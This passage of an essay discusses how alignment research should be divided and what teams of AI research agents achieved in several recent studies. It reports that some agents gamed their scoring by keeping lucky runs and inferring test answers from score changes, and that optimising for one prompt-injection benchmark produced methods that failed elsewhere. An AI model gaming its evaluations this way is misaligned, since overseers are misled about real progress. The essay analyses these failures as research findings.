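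How much researchers should concentrate on the leading agendas therefore depends largely on how confident they are in the assumption those agendas share. In the worked example, that assumption had a 50% chance of being true. Suppose a researcher can work on either a fourth agenda that relies on the assumption or an alternative that has a 20% chance of working if it is false and none if it is true. The alternative adds more to the chance that at least one agenda works unless the assumption is at least 84% likely to be true. If the alternative also has only a 50% chance of being ready in time, the threshold falls to 72%. Researchers whose confidence is above the threshold would add more by joining the mainstream, while those below it have a reason to work on something that most of their colleagues expect to fail.

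## Groups of AI agents as researchers

Arguments for concentrating on the leading agendas depend on research labour being scarce. AI agents, language models that can plan and run experiments by themselves, have made some of this labour very cheap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a cost of about $22 per agent-hour, including computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour.

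An attempt is worth making if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. Suppose success is worth $100,000 (an invented figure) and an attempt takes 100 hours. A person's attempt costs $15,000, so its chance of success must be more than 15%. An agent's attempt costs $2,200, so its chance must be more than 2.2%. On these figures, the newcomer's agenda, which has a 10% chance of success, is well worth an agent's time but not a person's, provided the agent is about as likely to succeed as she is.

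Cheap AI labour enlarges the field, and in Kitcher's model a larger field has more reason to cover unlikely methods. But copies of one AI may all choose the same method. If 100 agents come up with only five independent ideas, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%, compared with 63% for 100 such ideas.

### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model judges which of two chatbot answers is better, and it makes many mistakes. The agents have to use its judgements to train a larger model that is more accurate than its teacher. Their score is the share of the possible improvement they achieve:

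score = (larger model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (larger model's accuracy when trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger model would reach 80% by learning from correct answers, then the larger model scores 0.75 if it reaches 75% by learning from the teacher.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' work took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000 in total.

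Wen and colleagues also tested whether the agents' starting points mattered. They gave each agent in one team of nine a different and deliberately vague research direction, and let the agents in another team choose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The other team soon converged on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. In preliminary runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of more specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these. The ideas clustered around the same few methods, and many that sounded principled failed in practice.

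The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which the researchers call "alien", picked training examples partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. It scored 0.75. Thinking that an attempt will probably fail is a weak reason to skip it when it requires so few resources.

The comparison of starting points involved only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. The score of 0.97 is also inflated. Agents could submit answers as often as they liked, which let them keep lucky runs, and some worked out individual test answers by watching how their score changed. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small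 to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough.

### When different starting points didn't help

Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and posted the results to a shared leaderboard. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea they submitted. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this.

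Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. But cheap labour is useful because it allows that many attempts.

Those attempts were fairly similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. People can converge too. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method relied on the same basic mechanism. The agents' scores kept rising despite the similarity, and wider exploration was not associated with better results.

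Chen and colleagues then tried to widen the search for ways to resist jailbreaks. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven with one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different human idea for each agent. The researchers sorted every proposal into one of eight types of method. At first, the proposals from teams with five ideas were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 3.7 types, compared with 2.8 for teams with one shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals, and in the second half of the runs the figure was about 1.3 for all three kinds of team. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could have been due to chance.

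This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, possibly because the two studies involved different kinds of problems. If a known method can be improved step by step, agents that start with different ideas will end up with similar methods and lose little by it. Starting points should matter more when the best methods are very different from the popular ones. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and Chen and colleagues told their agents to drop the human idea if something else clearly worked better.

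In another experiment, the agents could train a model only with methods that an AI judge found surprising. They scored at least as well as unrestricted agents on the tests they were trying to improve on. In separate simulated conversations, their winning method was much safer on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty can therefore lead to a better method, but not reliably.

Preventing agents from seeing one another's work seems to be a poor way to get variety. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results on sycophancy, the team achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%. This is weak evidence because they ran each version only once, but it supports the same conclusion as the later criticism of Zollman's first model.

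### Getting an agent out of a rut

Copies of one model don't always end up in the same place. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran eight copies of an agent on the same programming problem, and their final scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each copy tended to settle on one approach and keep refining it, even when another copy had found something better. Cai and colleagues, who did the work at Microsoft Research, call these regions "idea basins". Their remedy has three steps:

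1. Four agents start from scratch, and the one with the highest score continues alone.
2. After a third of the budget, four new agents receive its files but not its chat history.
3. The best of the four continues, and the process repeats after two thirds of the budget.

This method averaged 0.78 across 13 tasks scored from 0 to 1. With the same budget, one uninterrupted run averaged 0.47 and the best of four separate runs averaged 0.54. Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the remedy separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the chat history raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. So an agent gets stuck partly because of its own earlier reasoning, and a fresh start is an easy way to help it make progress again.

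None of the 13 tasks is alignment research, and all of them have an automatic score. Without that score, nobody could tell which of the four agents should continue.

### The case for mixed teams

A fresh start can't produce an idea that the model never generates. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which a language model generated 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 5%, or about 200, were not duplicates. People often try to get more varied text by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent. According to research reviewed in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), this adds more incoherence than novelty, and the training that makes models helpful and safe also makes their output less varied.

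The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that developers should build varied groups of agents instead of a single superintelligent researcher. They expect such groups to search more widely and to avoid agreeing too soon. Some agents could also take risks while others stay close to the evidence, which is hard for one researcher to do at once. In human groups, variety causes friction and slows coordination, but AI agents can disagree without falling out, and a detour that would take human researchers years may require only some computing.

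Singer and Garzino Demo suggest varying the randomness of the agents' output, the perspectives the agents are prompted to take, and the underlying models. They expect varying the models to help most. If a model's training data contain nothing about a certain chemical reaction, a copy of that model prompted to act as a critic will probably miss the reaction too.

They report no experiment of their own, and one of their main examples is the standard history of stomach ulcers, which is doubtful. Using different models may also help less than they hope, because Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that even models from different families tend to produce similar ideas. Before paying for several models, a team that wants variety should measure how often its agents propose the same thing, as both Anthropic studies did.

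### A society of ten thousand agents

Asaria and colleagues at Transformer Lab want to organise agents through institutions like those of human science. They cite Kitcher on the division of labour and borrow roles from the landscape models. Some of their agents are mavericks, others are followers, and skeptics try to replicate or refute the other agents' results. A few hundred agents act as principal investigators, and each directs about a hundred others once it has a grant.

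A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget but never assigns tasks. Each principal investigator then writes a proposal or explains why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score every proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time. Because the society funds proposals in advance, a group loses no funding for a negative result, whereas human scientists get little credit for one under the priority rule.

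Asaria and colleagues have run this society with about ten thousand agents. The mayor asked for better ways to do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The groups filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them received grants. Much of the work converged on building a large model out of a smaller trained one. One group reported that this matched the quality of training from scratch with about 30% less computing. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has invited proposals to settle it.

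No outside reviewer has assessed these papers, and nobody has compared the society with a crowd of unorganised agents or a central planner on the same budget, so it's unclear whether the institutions helped. The groups also converged on one technique, though the mayor hadn't named one. This could mean the technique was promising or the agents thought alike. Asaria and colleagues mention a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents on the same budget.

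Their society also shows that the capacity to review work becomes scarce when labour is plentiful. One small call for proposals drew close to a hundred, and each one needed review.

### When nobody can check the answer

Cheap labour makes strict tests more important, because agents can try ideas far less likely than the 10% hypotheses considered earlier. Suppose they test 1,000 ideas, each with a 1% chance of being right, and the test again passes 80% of the right ones. The number of wrong ideas that also pass depends on how strict the test is:

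| Share of wrong ideas that pass the test | Right ideas that pass | Wrong ideas that pass | Chance that an idea that passed is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

The strictest test leaves researchers with nine ideas to examine, nearly all of them good, while the loosest leaves 58, mostly bad, and researchers may need months to find out which. Agents that optimise for the test make this worse, because they find ways to pass it without solving the problem. In one run, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse.

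Many alignment questions have no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of judging what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable one. Experts may disagree about this, and they may make systematic errors. Agents trained to satisfy these experts would then make mostly mistakes that people don't notice.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, also worry about correlated failure. Ten AI-written papers might each conclude that a new model is safe, yet all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A developer who counted the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a mistake.

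*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents do research without an automatic score. The team took the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents handled all the engineering and proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken. But within ten hours they had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

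Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model, that model failed in much the same ways. Wen and colleagues had suggested that agents may not need good research judgement if they try enough different things. That is plausible when a score can be used to identify the best attempt. In these two projects, the agents had the right sort of ideas and abandoned them, so more attempts would mainly have produced additional weak negative results.

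### What people still have to decide

Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without just exploiting them. People also have to decide which agendas receive computing time. Bowkis and colleagues consider this task hard to supervise, so a funder who delegated it to agents would struggle to tell whether they had chosen well.

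If a funder sent computing time wherever it produces the most measured progress, most of it would go to agendas with automatic scores, such as training models on feedback, which already has the most people working on it. Progress on mathematical agendas can be scored only partly automatically, because a computer can check a proof but a person still has to judge whether the theorem applies to a real AI system. To keep a varied portfolio, the funder would have to reserve some computing time, and probably more human time, for agendas whose progress is hard to measure.

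Agents also change the newcomer's choice. Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. If agents can do most of the work she would do on the 60% agenda, she adds less by joining it. The 10% agenda then becomes more attractive if it depends on judgement that agents lack. If agents can test the 10% agenda as well, she may contribute most by designing the test.

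Finally, people have to decide when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up too early, while Cai and colleagues' agents kept polishing mediocre approaches. One agent's failure is weak evidence that an approach is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives an approach a 10% chance of being right, and an agent would fail 90% of the time even if the approach were right. One failure should lower her estimate to about 9%. Ten independent failures should lower it to about 4%, but if all ten agents tried the same thing, it should stay near 9%. Before she closes an agenda because agents have failed at it, she should read enough of their work to find out how many different things they tried.
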